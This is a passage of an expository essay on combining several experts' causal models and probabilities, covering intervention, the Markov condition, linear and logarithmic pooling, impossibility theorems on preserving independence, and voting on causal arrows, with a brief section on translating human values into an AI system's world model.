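# Combining several people's causal models into one shared model

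## What it means to combine causal models

A causal model represents what affects what, for example that rain affects the harvest and the harvest affects whether people go hungry. People who have to act together often hold different causal models. Combining these means producing one model that the group can use to predict and to choose what to do. Statisticians have written a great deal about the related problem of merging experts' probabilities. Combining causal models has had much less attention, as Bradley, Dietrich and List noted when they set out the problem in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (2014). When Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern wrote *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), they knew of no work on it earlier than Bradley, Dietrich and List's. Interest has grown since, and *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) argues for building causal models from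 the knowledge of many people rather than on the authority of one.

### Three experts on famine

Bradley and colleagues imagine an aid agency that asks several experts about the risk of famine in a region so that it can plan its relief work. The experts agree that the relevant variables are rainfall (R), crop yield (Y), political conflict (P) and famine (F). They also agree that rainfall affects yields and that yields affect famine (R→Y→F), but they disagree about the effects of conflict. Expert 1 thinks that conflict causes famine directly, and adds the arrow P→F. Expert 2 thinks that conflict contributes to famine only by disrupting farming, and adds P→Y. Expert 3 thinks that conflict disrupts both farming and the distribution of food, and adds both arrows.

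Each of these opinions is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and with no path of arrows that leads back to its start. "Directly" means only that the influence does not run through another variable in the same graph. If somebody added a variable for blocked roads, expert 1 could replace P→F with arrows from conflict to blocked roads and from blocked roads to famine, without changing any belief about the region. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, so expert 2, who omits P→F, denies that conflict can starve people who have already harvested their crops.

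### Seeing a variable and setting it

A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes it easier to see how one variable depends on another, and how observing something differs from bringing it about.

Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency (K) that she cannot feel. It tends to make her eat a banana (B), and it tends to give her a migraine (M). Bananas do not affect migraines. The graph is B←K→M. She is deficient on 20% of mornings. On those mornings she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other mornings both probabilities are 0.1.

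A structural causal model is a causal graph plus, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and outside factors. The following equations reproduce Cheryl's numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An outside factor sets K to 1 one time in five. B equals K, except that one time in ten an outside factor flips it. M also equals K, with the same kind of exception. The three outside factors are independent.

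Out of 1,000 mornings, Cheryl is deficient on 200 and eats a banana on 180 of those. She also eats one on 80 of the other 800 mornings. She gets a migraine on 162 of the 180 banana mornings when she is deficient and on 8 of the 80 when she is not, which makes 170 migraines in 260 banana mornings. Someone who sees Cheryl eat a banana should therefore put the probability of a migraine at 170/260, or about 0.65, compared with about 0.12 on mornings without a banana. Someone going only by these two probabilities would advise Cheryl to give up bananas.

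That would be a mistake, because her choosing to eat a banana is different from her being seen to eat one. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to x from outside the model. It removes the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To work out do(B = 1), we replace the equation for B with B = 1. Cheryl now eats a banana on all 1,000 mornings, but she is still deficient on only 200 of them, and she gets a migraine on 180 + 80 = 260. The probability of a migraine is therefore 0.26, and it is the same under do(B = 0), because eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency only when the deficiency causes her to eat it.

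The remaining tool is the Markov condition. Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that it does not itself affect. Once we know whether Cheryl is deficient, the banana tells us nothing more about the migraine. An equivalent way to put it is that the probability of any full description of the morning splits into one factor per variable:

Pr(K, B, M) = Pr(K) × Pr(B | K) × Pr(M | K)

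An intervention on B replaces the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged. The condition always holds when the outside factors are independent of one another, as they are here, but it can fail when a model leaves out a cause that two of its variables share.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three variables joined by two arrows can be arranged in only three ways, which together imply two patterns of independence. In a chain such as R→Y→F, rainfall and famine are correlated, but they become independent once the yield is known. A common cause, like Cheryl's deficiency, gives the same pattern, since its two effects are correlated until the state of the cause is known.

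A common effect, a variable with arrows into it from two others (statisticians call it a collider), works the opposite way. Its causes start out independent and become dependent when we learn the effect. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial on the website of a program for drawing causal graphs, explains that finding one cause was present makes the other less likely, or "explained away". Suppose, as expert 1 does, that harvest failure and conflict are separate causes of famine. Suppose also that each occurs independently in one year in five, and that either is enough to cause a famine. Then 36 out of 100 years have a famine, and 20 of those have conflict, so learning of a famine raises the probability of conflict from 20% to about 56%. If we then learn that the harvest failed, the probability drops back to 20%. If we learn instead that the harvest was good, conflict is certain.

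The chain, the reversed chain and the common cause all imply the same independencies. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what an intervention would do, so merging their probabilities is a different task from merging their causal beliefs.

With these patterns one can read off where the famine experts differ.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
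| Arrows added to R→Y→F | P→F | P→Y | P→Y and P→F |
| Are rainfall and conflict independent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are conflict and yield independent? | Yes | No | No |
| Does rainfall still bear on famine once the yield is known? | No | No | Yes |
| If the agency fixes the yield itself, does conflict still affect famine? | Yes | No | Yes |

(The Markov condition promises independence where arrows are missing. It does not promise dependence where they are present, since two influences can happen to cancel, so the "No" answers on independence, and the "Yes" answers in the last two rows, describe what one would ordinarily expect.)

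Expert 3's answer in the fourth row, which looks odd, follows from one extra arrow in the model. For this expert, the yield is a common effect of rainfall and conflict. A poor harvest in a wet year therefore points to conflict, which also raises the risk of famine separately from its effect on the yield. The rainfall record is thus still worth collecting when the yield is known, unless the conflict is known as well.

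The last row probably matters most to the agency. If expert 2 is right, a scheme that guaranteed the harvest would protect the region's food supply from war. According to the other two experts, it would not.

### What a group can combine

In the theory of group decisions, a profile is the list of the models or judgments that the members of a group hold, one per person. In the famine example, the profile is the list of the three experts' graphs. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile and returns one model or judgment for the group. One such rule keeps the arrows that a majority accepts, and here it returns expert 3's graph. Another keeps only the arrows that everyone accepts, and it leaves conflict with no arrows, although each expert thinks that conflict matters. Few groups would choose a rule that always returns expert 1's graph, but it is also an aggregation rule under this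 definition.

Sensible-looking rules that combine judgments one variable at a time can break an equation that every member accepts, even when each member's judgments are consistent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve graphs. Three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All accept that GDP is the product of the other two, and each expert's figures multiply correctly. The first expert forecasts 116 thousand euros, 25 million workers and 2,900 billion euros; the second, 87 thousand, 39 million and 3,393 billion; and the third, 106 thousand, 26 million and 2,756 billion. If the panel takes the median of each quantity, it forecasts 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to 2,756 billion. Averaging also fails, because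 the average output per worker and average number of workers multiply to 3,090 billion, while the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion.

People can disagree about several parts of a causal model, including its arrows and its probabilities. A group can vote on the arrows, though Bradley and colleagues proved that no voting rule meets a short list of natural requirements. Experts who draw the same graph may still disagree about how often conflict breaks out, or how likely famine is after a bad harvest. Averaging their probabilities can make variables dependent that every expert considers independent, such as rainfall and conflict. Bradley and colleagues therefore propose settling the arrows first and then the probabilities.

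A causal model's equations contain information that its graph leaves out. Suppose two people draw the same graph, in which harvest failure and conflict both have arrows to famine. One thinks either is enough to cause famine, and the other thinks it takes both. In a year with a failed harvest and a war, the first expects famine even after a ceasefire, while the second expects a ceasefire to prevent it. A vote on which arrows to include would not reveal this disagreement. Dietrich and List show how to represent it by adding a variable whose value specifies which equation holds, so that people can take positions on that as they do on anything else. Alrajeh and colleagues work with the equations directly, and merge two models only when they pass a compatibility test.

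All this assumes that people use the same variables, and often they do not. Alrajeh and colleagues point out that experts may focus on different aspects of a problem and so include different variables in their models. An agronomist might include soil moisture and seed quality where expert 1 has only "crop yield". The choice of variables matters because the Markov condition can hold for fine variables and fail for coarse ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common cause recorded only as "high" or "low". Its two effects will usually stay correlated within each of those classes, because each effect still carries information about the cause's exact level, and a reader of the coarse model could mistake the remaining correlation for a causal link between the effects. Models that differ in this way need a translation between their variables before they can be combined by voting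 or averaging.

Combining models may lose information at every layer. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* raises the concern that collapsing diverse structures into a single graph can hide valuable information, and the famine case is a small example. If an agency adopts the majority's graph, its chart shows the arrow P→F but doesn't record that one expert thought the arrow was not there.

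### Whose variables do values refer to?

A less familiar form of the same question arises when people want an AI system to act on human values. A world model is an agent's representation of what exists and how it works, here assumed to be a causal model. People's values are about things in their world models. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the AI research site Alignment Forum, works this out for an idealised person who reasons with a causal graph. This person never directly observes most of what they care about. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, including strangers they will never meet. The things the person values are therefore hidden variables that they infer, and some may match nothing in the world. The essay gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

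An AI system that tries to help such a person can plan with the person's model, which may predict badly, or with its own, which may not include the things the person values. The two models could differ greatly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that has learned a more precise or more comprehensive model than the people who question it. Value transfer is an attempt to avoid both problems by translating what people value from the variables of their own models into the variables of the system's model.

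De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave an early formal version. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc looks for a map φ, possibly probabilistic, from the states of the new model to those of the old, chosen so that each model can replace the other as well as possible in predicting movements and sensations. If U is the old measure of value, the new one is U applied after φ, so a new state gets the value of its old counterpart. In a computer run, the new right end mapped to the old right end, and the middle square mapped to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal therefore became standing on the new rightmost square, as intended. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it required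 too much computation for large models. He also had a harder case in mind, in which an agent's goal concerns the movement of atoms and the agent then adopts a quantum physics where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

Everything so far concerns one person and one system, but people may also differ from each other. Two agents can make the same predictions with different hidden variables, so *Natural Latents* (2025) asks when translation is possible at all, both between humans and AI systems and between humans from different cultures. The famine experts might have a similar problem among themselves. Suppose that all three want above all to avoid famine, and that an AI system's model has no famine variable, only the meals of each household, the price of grain in each market and the state of each road. Expert 2 thinks conflict cannot cause famine once the harvest is safe, while expert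 1 thinks famine can happen even when the granaries are full. They may mean the same thing by "famine" and disagree about its causes, or one may mean a shortage of grain and the other may mean people not eating. How to translate "famine" into the AI system's variables depends on which of these is true.

One could merge the people's models first and translate once, or translate for each person separately and then merge, but there is no guarantee yet that the two procedures give the same result. Transferring values out of "the human world model" also requires that there be a single such model. If actual people's models differ in their arrows, probabilities, equations and variables, it is unclear whether the phrase refers to anything definite.

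## Averaging probabilities and losing agreed independencies

Experts often report probabilities without drawing a causal graph. An aid agency might pool these probabilities and hope that the result preserves the causal judgments the experts share. Bradley and colleagues call this one-stage aggregation and propose a minimal test for it. If every expert thinks, on causal grounds, that drought and conflict are independent, the two should also be independent in the group's probabilities. Almost all the pooling rules that statisticians have proposed fail this test.

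### The linear pool

The obvious way to combine probabilities is to average them. The linear pool gives any event X the probability

Pr(X) = w₁Pr₁(X) + w₂Pr₂(X) + … + wₙPrₙ(X)

where Prᵢ(X) is the probability that person i gives to X. The weights are zero or more, add up to one, and stay the same for every event. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights the group is 50% sure. If the third epidemiologist doesn't work directly on polio and gets a weight of 1/5, against 2/5 for each of the others, the figure is 46%.

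Besides being simple, linear pools are the only rules that meet two conditions when there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities, as Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. The first condition, event-wise independence, requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that same event. Despite its name, this condition does not concern whether two events are independent of each other. The second, zero preservation, requires the group to give probability zero to any event that all its members give probability zero.

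This follows, roughly, from the way probabilities add. If X and Y cannot both happen, each member's probability for "X or Y" is the sum of their probabilities for X and for Y, and the group's probabilities must add up in the same way. A function of the members' numbers that always preserves these sums and is never negative must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. Zero preservation removes the constant, which excludes rules such as giving a tenth of the weight to some fixed outside opinion.

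Both conditions can be disputed. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, defend event-wise independence as the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. It also takes less information to apply, and it stops whoever sets the agenda from shifting the probability of one event by adding or removing others. But they find it implausible for composite events. A group deciding how likely "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" is would surely want to consider what its members think about each event separately. Bradley and colleagues object that a linear pool has to give each expert the same weight on everything, when an agency would want to trust climatologists more on rainfall and political scientists more on conflict.

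"Drought and conflict" is also a composite event, and the problem with independence starts here. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, work through a case with two unnamed events, which we'll call drought and conflict. Expert 1 gives each a probability of 0.5. Expert 2 gives drought 0.8 and conflict 0.6. Both experts consider them independent, so each calculates the probability of any combination by multiplying. The agency weights the experts equally.

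| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | What independence would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought and conflict | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.3575 |
| Drought only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.2925 |
| Conflict only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.1925 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.1575 |

(Pennock and Wellman print 0.41 for drought only, a slip for 0.285.)

The linear pool gives drought a probability of 0.65 and conflict 0.55. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.3575, but the pool gives 0.365. The agency would therefore treat news of a conflict as slight evidence of a drought, although neither expert thinks it is.

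The size of the gap is easy to work out in general. Let the first expert have weight w and give the two events probabilities p₁ and q₁, and let the second have weight 1−w and give them p₂ and q₂. Subtract the product of the averages from the average of the products:

wp₁q₁ + (1−w)p₂q₂ − [wp₁ + (1−w)p₂][wq₁ + (1−w)q₂] = w(1−w)(p₁−p₂)(q₁−q₂)

(When we multiply out, p₁q₁ and p₂q₂ each have the coefficient w(1−w), and p₁q₂ and p₂q₁ each have −w(1−w).) Here the gap is 0.25 × (−0.3) × (−0.1) = 0.0075. In general, the gap is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree on the probability of at least one event. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983).

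The gap can be much larger than 0.0075. Suppose a pessimist gives drought and conflict probabilities of 0.9 each and an optimist gives them 0.1 each. The average for each event is 0.5, while the average for both together is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. On learning of a drought, the agency would raise its probability of conflict from 50% to 82%. With more than two experts, the gap is the weighted covariance of their two sets of probabilities, so it is positive whenever the experts who expect drought also tend to expect conflict. It can also happen to be zero even though the experts disagree about both events.

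Averaging can also remove a dependence that everyone agrees on. Suppose two people each give two events a probability of 0.5. One is sure that the events will occur together or not at all, and the other is sure that exactly one will occur. The equal-weight average gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, which makes the events independent. Similarly, if two people are certain that a policy matters and disagree only about whether it helps or harms, their averaged probabilities can imply that it makes no difference. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) consider a condition that would rule out both failures. Under this condition, when people who give each other's opinions equal weight initially agree that two things are conditionally independent, or that they are dependent, their revised probabilities should not reverse that agreement.

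### The logarithmic pool

The main alternative is to multiply the probabilities instead of adding them. Call a complete description of what happens, such as "drought but no conflict", a state. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities for each state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

Pr(ω) = Pr₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Prₙ(ω)^wₙ ÷ (the sum of this product over all states)

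The probability of an event is then the sum of the probabilities of its states.

For the two experts above, the logarithmic pool gives a probability of 0.3670 to drought and conflict together, 0.2997 to drought only, 0.1835 to conflict only and 0.1498 to neither. Drought now has a probability of 0.6667 and conflict 0.5505, and these multiply to 0.3670, so the events are still independent. They stay independent because each expert's probability for a state is a number for drought times a number for conflict. Raising these products to powers, multiplying them together and rescaling the results gives products of the same form.

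When everyone learns the same fact, the logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. A linear pool has it only if one person has all the weight.

The problem arises with a third variable. Suppose two people watch a machine that tosses two fair coins, A and B, independently, and sometimes rings a bell, C. They agree about the coins and about how likely the bell is to ring after every result except two heads. After two heads, one puts the probability of a ring at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Both share the causal graph A→C←B, in which the bell is a common effect of the coins.

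To find the pooled probability of a result for the coins, we add up the geometric averages for "bell" and "no bell". Where the two people agree, these add up to the full 1/4. For two heads they come to

1/4 × [√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9)] = 1/4 × 0.6

The relative weights are therefore 0.6 for two heads and 1 for each of the other three results. After rescaling, the probability that A lands heads is 1.6/3.6, or about 0.444, although both people said 0.5. The probability that A landed heads is 0.5 if B lands tails, but 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 if B lands heads. The coins are now dependent in the group's model only because its members disagree about the bell.

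This happens because the geometric average of two different numbers is always lower than their arithmetic average, so the logarithmic pool takes probability away from the situations people disagree about. The linear pool does better in this case because the two people agree about the coins, and averaging identical numbers leaves them unchanged. In the famine example, if experts agree completely about how likely drought and conflict are but disagree about how likely a famine is when both strike, the logarithmic pool lowers the probability that drought and conflict coincide.

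Elkin and Pettigrew give a related example with a single variable, where the pooled result depends on how finely the weather is described. Rodrigo thinks heavy rain has a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan swaps the probabilities of heavy and light rain but agrees on no rain. If they pool over these three possibilities, the probability of no rain rises above 0.51. If they pool over only "rain" and "no rain", it stays at 0.5.

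### What the theorems rule out

Somebody might hope to find a better formula, but there is very little room for one. Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, proved an impossibility theorem that Pennock and Wellman state in terms of three conditions:

- **Independence preservation.** If every member judges two events independent, they are independent in the group's probabilities. This applies to any two events whatever, including complicated combinations of simpler ones.
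- **Proportional dependence on states.** The group's probability for a state is proportional to some function of the members' probabilities for that state. The linear and logarithmic pools both satisfy this.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no member whose probabilities always become the group's.

No rule satisfies all three with five or more states. The logarithmic pool could succeed with drought and conflict alone because two yes-or-no events make only four states.

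Pennock and Wellman thought that the first condition might be too strong. In a model with seven basic events, it would protect an agreed independence between "the third but not the seventh" and "either the fourth but not the second, or the seventh", which few modellers would care about. They therefore weakened the condition to cover only pairs of basic events, which have their own nodes in a graph, and called the weaker version event independence preservation.

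This admits one more rule, a useless one that ignores all the members and gives every state the same probability. All the basic events are then independent, so the rule never loses an agreed independence among them. To exclude it, Pennock and Wellman add unanimity, the condition that if all members have exactly the same probabilities, the group has them too. They prove (Proposition 1) that no rule satisfies event independence preservation, proportional dependence on states, unanimity and non-dictatorship together. The proof uses three basic events. Two would not be enough, because the logarithmic pool then satisfies all four conditions.

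The main step in the proof, which Pennock and Wellman adapt from Genest and Wagner, shows why only averaging is left. Suppose everyone thinks that A and B are independent, with probabilities 2/3 and 2/5. Everyone then gives "neither A nor B" a probability of 1/5. A third event, C, divides this 1/5 into two states, "neither, with C" and "neither, without C", to which a member gives probabilities x and y. As long as x + y = 1/5, the member can change x and y without changing any opinion about A and B.

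Now look at the group. A and B are independent exactly when

weight of "both" × weight of "neither" = weight of "A only" × weight of "B only"

Three of these weights stay the same when the members change only their x and y, so the weight of "neither" must too. By proportional dependence on states, that weight is a function g of everyone's x plus the same function of everyone's y. This sum must therefore depend only on each member's total x + y. Genest and Wagner showed that g must then be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities plus a constant. Unanimity makes the constant zero, which leaves the linear pool, and that has already failed on drought and conflict.

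The logarithmic pool fails at this step. If two equally weighted people both split the 1/5 evenly, the geometric averages are 0.1 and 0.1, and "neither" has a weight of 0.2. If one instead splits it into 0.18 and 0.02 and the other into 0.02 and 0.18, the averages are 0.06 and 0.06, and the weight falls to 0.12. This is the same factor of 0.6 as in the case of the coins and the bell, and it arises for the same reason.

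The argument works only if people can change x and y freely. If they thought that all three events were completely independent, they would lose this freedom, because C would have to divide "neither" in the same proportion as it divides everything else. Pennock and Wellman therefore narrow the problem in their Corollary 1, which shows that no rule can meet the other three conditions and preserve even one kind of agreed independence between basic events, where at least one member thinks that the events would become dependent once something else was known. This happens when events have a common effect, as with drought and conflict once we learn that there has been a famine. *Graphical Models for Groups*, a later article on pooling beliefs and sharing risks, likewise concludes that no rule for pooling beliefs can preserve every independence that a graph with arrows can represent.

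### Why undirected graphs escape

Pennock and Wellman also have a positive result for Markov networks, which join variables by lines without arrowheads. Each variable in a Markov network is independent of all the others once we know the values of its neighbours, the variables it is directly joined to. Pennock and Wellman's Proposition 3 is that the logarithmic pool preserves any agreed independence of this kind. If everyone agrees that a variable A is independent of a group of variables X given another group W, and A, W and X together include every variable in the model, then A is also independent of X given W in the logarithmic pool.

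The proof extends the argument about drought and conflict. Everyone's probability for a state is a number that depends on A and W, times a number that depends on W and X, and geometric averaging keeps that form. A, W and X must together include every variable, because any other variable would have to be summed over, and the sum may not have that form. The claim that the two coins are independent doesn't involve the bell, so checking it meant summing over "bell" and "no bell", which produced the 0.6.

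In a Markov network, learning more can only block the connections between variables, so two independent variables stay independent whatever else we find out. This property is called strong union. Because of it, a Markov network cannot represent two causes that are independent only until we learn their common effect. To turn a causal graph into a Markov network, we draw a line between any two variables that share an effect, then remove the arrowheads. The network for the coins and the bell has a line between the coins, so it doesn't represent them as independent, and there is no independence between them for the logarithmic pool to violate.

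The result is of limited use to the aid agency. When people's Markov networks differ, the group can use a network that contains every line in any of them, and the logarithmic pool will satisfy the independencies in that network. For the three famine experts of the previous section, the combined network joins every pair of variables except rainfall and famine. It keeps one agreed independence, that rainfall and famine are independent once both yield and conflict are known. All three experts also think that rainfall and conflict are independent, but the network has a line between those two, so it doesn't preserve that independence. The network also has no arrows, so the agency could not use it to work out what would happen if it guaranteed the harvest.

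### Do agreed independencies deserve protection?

Losing the independencies that a group's members agree on matters little if the group has no reason to keep them. In 1977 Laddaga raised this loss as a problem for averaging. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* that it was of little importance. As Elkin and Pettigrew report their view, people are unlikely to take much interest in the dependencies that averaging introduces. Genest and Wagner took their own impossibility theorem as evidence that independence preservation was unreasonable to require.

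It is unreasonable to require that averaging preserve every independence the group agrees on. With a fair die, "an even number" and "a one or a two" are independent, since 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but nobody thinks this reflects how dice work. Two people with different opinions about a loaded die could both happen to find those events independent, and it wouldn't matter if averaging their probabilities lost that independence.

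But some losses look costly. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine Bill and Sue, who disagree about a biased coin and about today's weather but agree that the two are independent. Bill gives heads a probability of 1/4 and rain 7/10, while Sue gives heads 3/5 and rain 2/5. They average their probabilities and bet as a team. If they average their probabilities for heads and rain together, the fair price of a bet that pays $1,000 on that combination is $207.50. If they instead multiply their average for heads by their average for rain, it is $233.75. A bookmaker who knows that they accept both methods can buy a $1,000 bet on each of the four combinations of coin and weather at the lower of the two prices. He pays $947.50 in total and exactly one bet pays out, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens.

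I wouldn't put much weight on this argument by itself.

The bookmaker can exploit only a group that averages its probabilities and still insists on the old independence. Bill and Sue could instead accept that, for them as a team, the coin and the weather are now related, which would leave the bookmaker no second price to choose.

Elkin and Wheeler's *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example in which averaging loses an independence that both people agree on. Meteorologist One gives rain in Riga tomorrow a probability of 40% and heads on today's toss of a biased coin 20%. Meteorologist Two gives them 55% and 60%. Both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather. Their equal-weight average puts rain at 47.5%, but this rises to 51.25% if the coin lands heads and falls to 45% if it lands tails. Meteorologists who accepted these numbers should be willing to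 pay at least a fraction of a cent to see the coin before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd.

The equal-weight average is less absurd if it is read as the probabilities of an onlooker who thinks that one of the two meteorologists is right about everything but has no idea which. If the coin lands heads, the onlooker raises Two's weight to 3/4 and lowers One's to 1/4, because Two thought heads three times as likely as One did. The probability of rain becomes 1/4 × 40% + 3/4 × 55% = 51.25%. On this reading, the new correlation between the coin and rain comes from uncertainty about who is right. The coin has no influence on the weather, but how it lands is evidence about which meteorologist is right.

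A theorem by Raiffa, which Elkin and Pettigrew describe, generalizes this point. Suppose a group uses a linear pool both before and after learning something, and the later pool is the earlier one updated in the ordinary way. Then each member's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to what the group learned. Elkin and Pettigrew find this sensible. If Daniel thought it very likely that a horse won yesterday, Fang thought it very unlikely, and the horse did win, then Daniel has earned more weight for today's race.

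Whether the meteorologists should pay to see the coin therefore depends on whether being right about coins goes with being right about the weather. The linear pool assumes that whoever is right about one is also right about the other. If who is right about the coin instead has no bearing on who is right about the rain, there are four equally likely cases, since either meteorologist may be right on either subject. Averaging over them gives heads and rain together a probability of 0.19, which is 0.4 × 0.475, so the two remain independent. A shared track record is plausible for yesterday's race and today's, but not for coins and rain. For drought and conflict, it probably depends on the experts.

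Even where the correlation is reasonable, it would be a mistake to put it into the causal graph as an arrow. Pennock and Wellman note that Yule recognised as early as 1903 that averaging two distributions can mask an independence that both share. The accurate graph for the onlooker has an extra variable, "which expert is right", with arrows to both drought and conflict. That variable is a common cause, like Cheryl's potassium deficiency. If the agency brokered a peace, this would leave the probability of drought where it was, even though news of a peace would lower it. (Averaging what the experts predict for each intervention is a different procedure from averaging their probabilities and then looking for causes in the result.)

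Accuracy provides another argument for averaging. Suppose we score a set of probabilities by its squared distance from the truth, so that lower scores are better. Pettigrew proved in 2019 that if a group adopts probabilities that are not a linear pool of its members', there is an alternative that every member expects to score better. No such alternative exists if the group adopts a linear pool.

This conflicts with keeping independence. The last column of the drought and conflict table keeps the events independent, but it is not a linear pool of the two experts' probabilities at any weights. Both experts would expect a better squared-distance score from an average that gives expert 1 about 51% of the weight. The difference is tiny, but it means that two experts who believe drought and conflict are independent would both prefer, for accuracy, probabilities that make them dependent. An agency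 may consider this a decisive reason to average if it wants a summary that all its experts can accept, but it has less reason to do so if it wants to know what affects what.

### Pooling into a set of probabilities

All the impossibility results assume that the group must assign one probability to each event. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, question that assumption, as do Elkin and Wheeler. They allow the group's opinion to be a set of probability distributions. The meteorologists' opinion about rain might then be a range from 40% to 55%.

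It matters which distributions go into the set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana study convex pooling, which includes every weighted average of the members' distributions. The group's range of probabilities for an event then depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the result is the same whether they pool or update first. No single-valued rule can have both of these attractive properties without a dictator. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* shows that the order also makes no difference for several other kinds of updating.

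But a convex pool includes the equal-weight average, in which the coin is relevant to the rain. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* gives an example of this conflict, using two variables that are independent in each of two distributions. In the equal-weight average of those distributions, the probability that both variables are zero is 5/18, while independence would require 1/4.

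One response, which goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to count one thing as irrelevant to another if learning the first leaves the whole set of probabilities for the second unchanged. The meteorologists' convex pool meets this condition. Learning that the coin landed heads changes the weights in the averages, but the averages still cover the range from 40% to 55%. The coin is therefore irrelevant to rain for the group as a whole, although rain and the coin are dependent in nearly every distribution in the set.

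The other response is to leave the averages out of the set and keep only the members' own distributions. Every independence that all the members accept then holds in every distribution in the set. Elkin and Pettigrew find that only this rule, of those they survey, satisfies all their conditions, including independence preservation.

The rule succeeds because it hardly combines anything. It returns the set of the members' distributions, which the group already had, and drops the record of who held which view. It also doesn't weight the members. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert with unsupported views who knows how the group will pool can submit an extreme probability and stretch the group's range to something like 1% to 99%. A group that has to act on such a range needs a further rule for choosing.

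Vagueness may sometimes have benefits of its own. Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, simulated populations of agents who learn from noisy evidence and from one another. Each agent has a set of states that it considers possible. When two agents meet, if their sets are similar enough, they keep only the states they have in common. Otherwise, they keep every state that either considers possible. When the population started with a strong bias towards false beliefs, requiring more similarity before agents narrowed their sets could make the agents more accurate in the end. The agents don't assign probabilities, so the result doesn't bear on independence, but it is some evidence that groups can end up less accurate by settling on a precise opinion too soon.

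### Keeping the independencies that have causal grounds

A group that wants single probabilities can still preserve an independence if it chooses beforehand which one to preserve. The drought and conflict experts could average their probabilities for each event, getting 0.65 and 0.55, and then multiply to get the probabilities of the combinations, which gives the last column of the table. The theorems don't apply here because the group's probability for "drought and conflict" depends on the experts' separate probabilities for drought and for conflict, not only on their probabilities for the combination.

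Several authors have developed versions of this idea. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* proposes pooling the probabilities of basic events first, then using the results to constrain the probabilities of derivative events. In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, Wagner (2009) finds that, with a few exceptions, people who average as equals cannot have a rule that preserves independencies in every possible profile. He therefore looks for ways to preserve the important independencies in the one profile that a group actually has.

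Bradley and colleagues argue that a group should keep the independencies that rest on causal judgments its members share, and they reject Genest and Wagner's conclusion that trying to preserve agreed independencies was a mistake altogether. The experts on drought and conflict agree that neither affects the other and that nothing else connects them, whereas the two people with the loaded die have no such reason to think that "even" and "a one or a two" are independent.

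People with different causal graphs can accept the same independence, so a group cannot tell from probabilities alone whether its members agree for the same reasons. Bradley and colleagues point out that a rule that uses only probabilities would have to treat both kinds of agreement the same way. To tell them apart, the group has to ask its members for their graphs. To use those graphs in the shared model, it has to decide which arrows to accept before it pools any probabilities.

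## Voting on each causal arrow

The most direct way to settle on a graph is to vote separately on every possible arrow. Four variables allow twelve arrows, since each variable could have one to any of the other three. Under a threshold rule, an arrow enters the group's graph if at least k of the n members have it in their own. Majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above n/2, the unanimity rule sets it to n, and the union rule sets it to 1, so a single person can add an arrow.

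In the famine example, R→Y and Y→F get three votes each, P→F and P→Y get two each, and the other eight arrows get none. So majority rule and the union rule both return expert 3's graph, while unanimity keeps only R→Y→F.

Neither graph fully matches what the experts believe. If the group adopts the unanimity graph and then chooses probabilities that fit it, as Bradley and colleagues propose, it has to treat conflict and famine as independent, which none of the experts believes. In the majority graph, conflict causes famine by two routes, although two of the three experts think there is only one. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes the same pattern in a court. Two of three judges find that a contract forbade an act, and two find that the defendant did it. But only one judge finds both, so a majority rejects liability even though it follows from the two majority findings.

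### A majority for a loop

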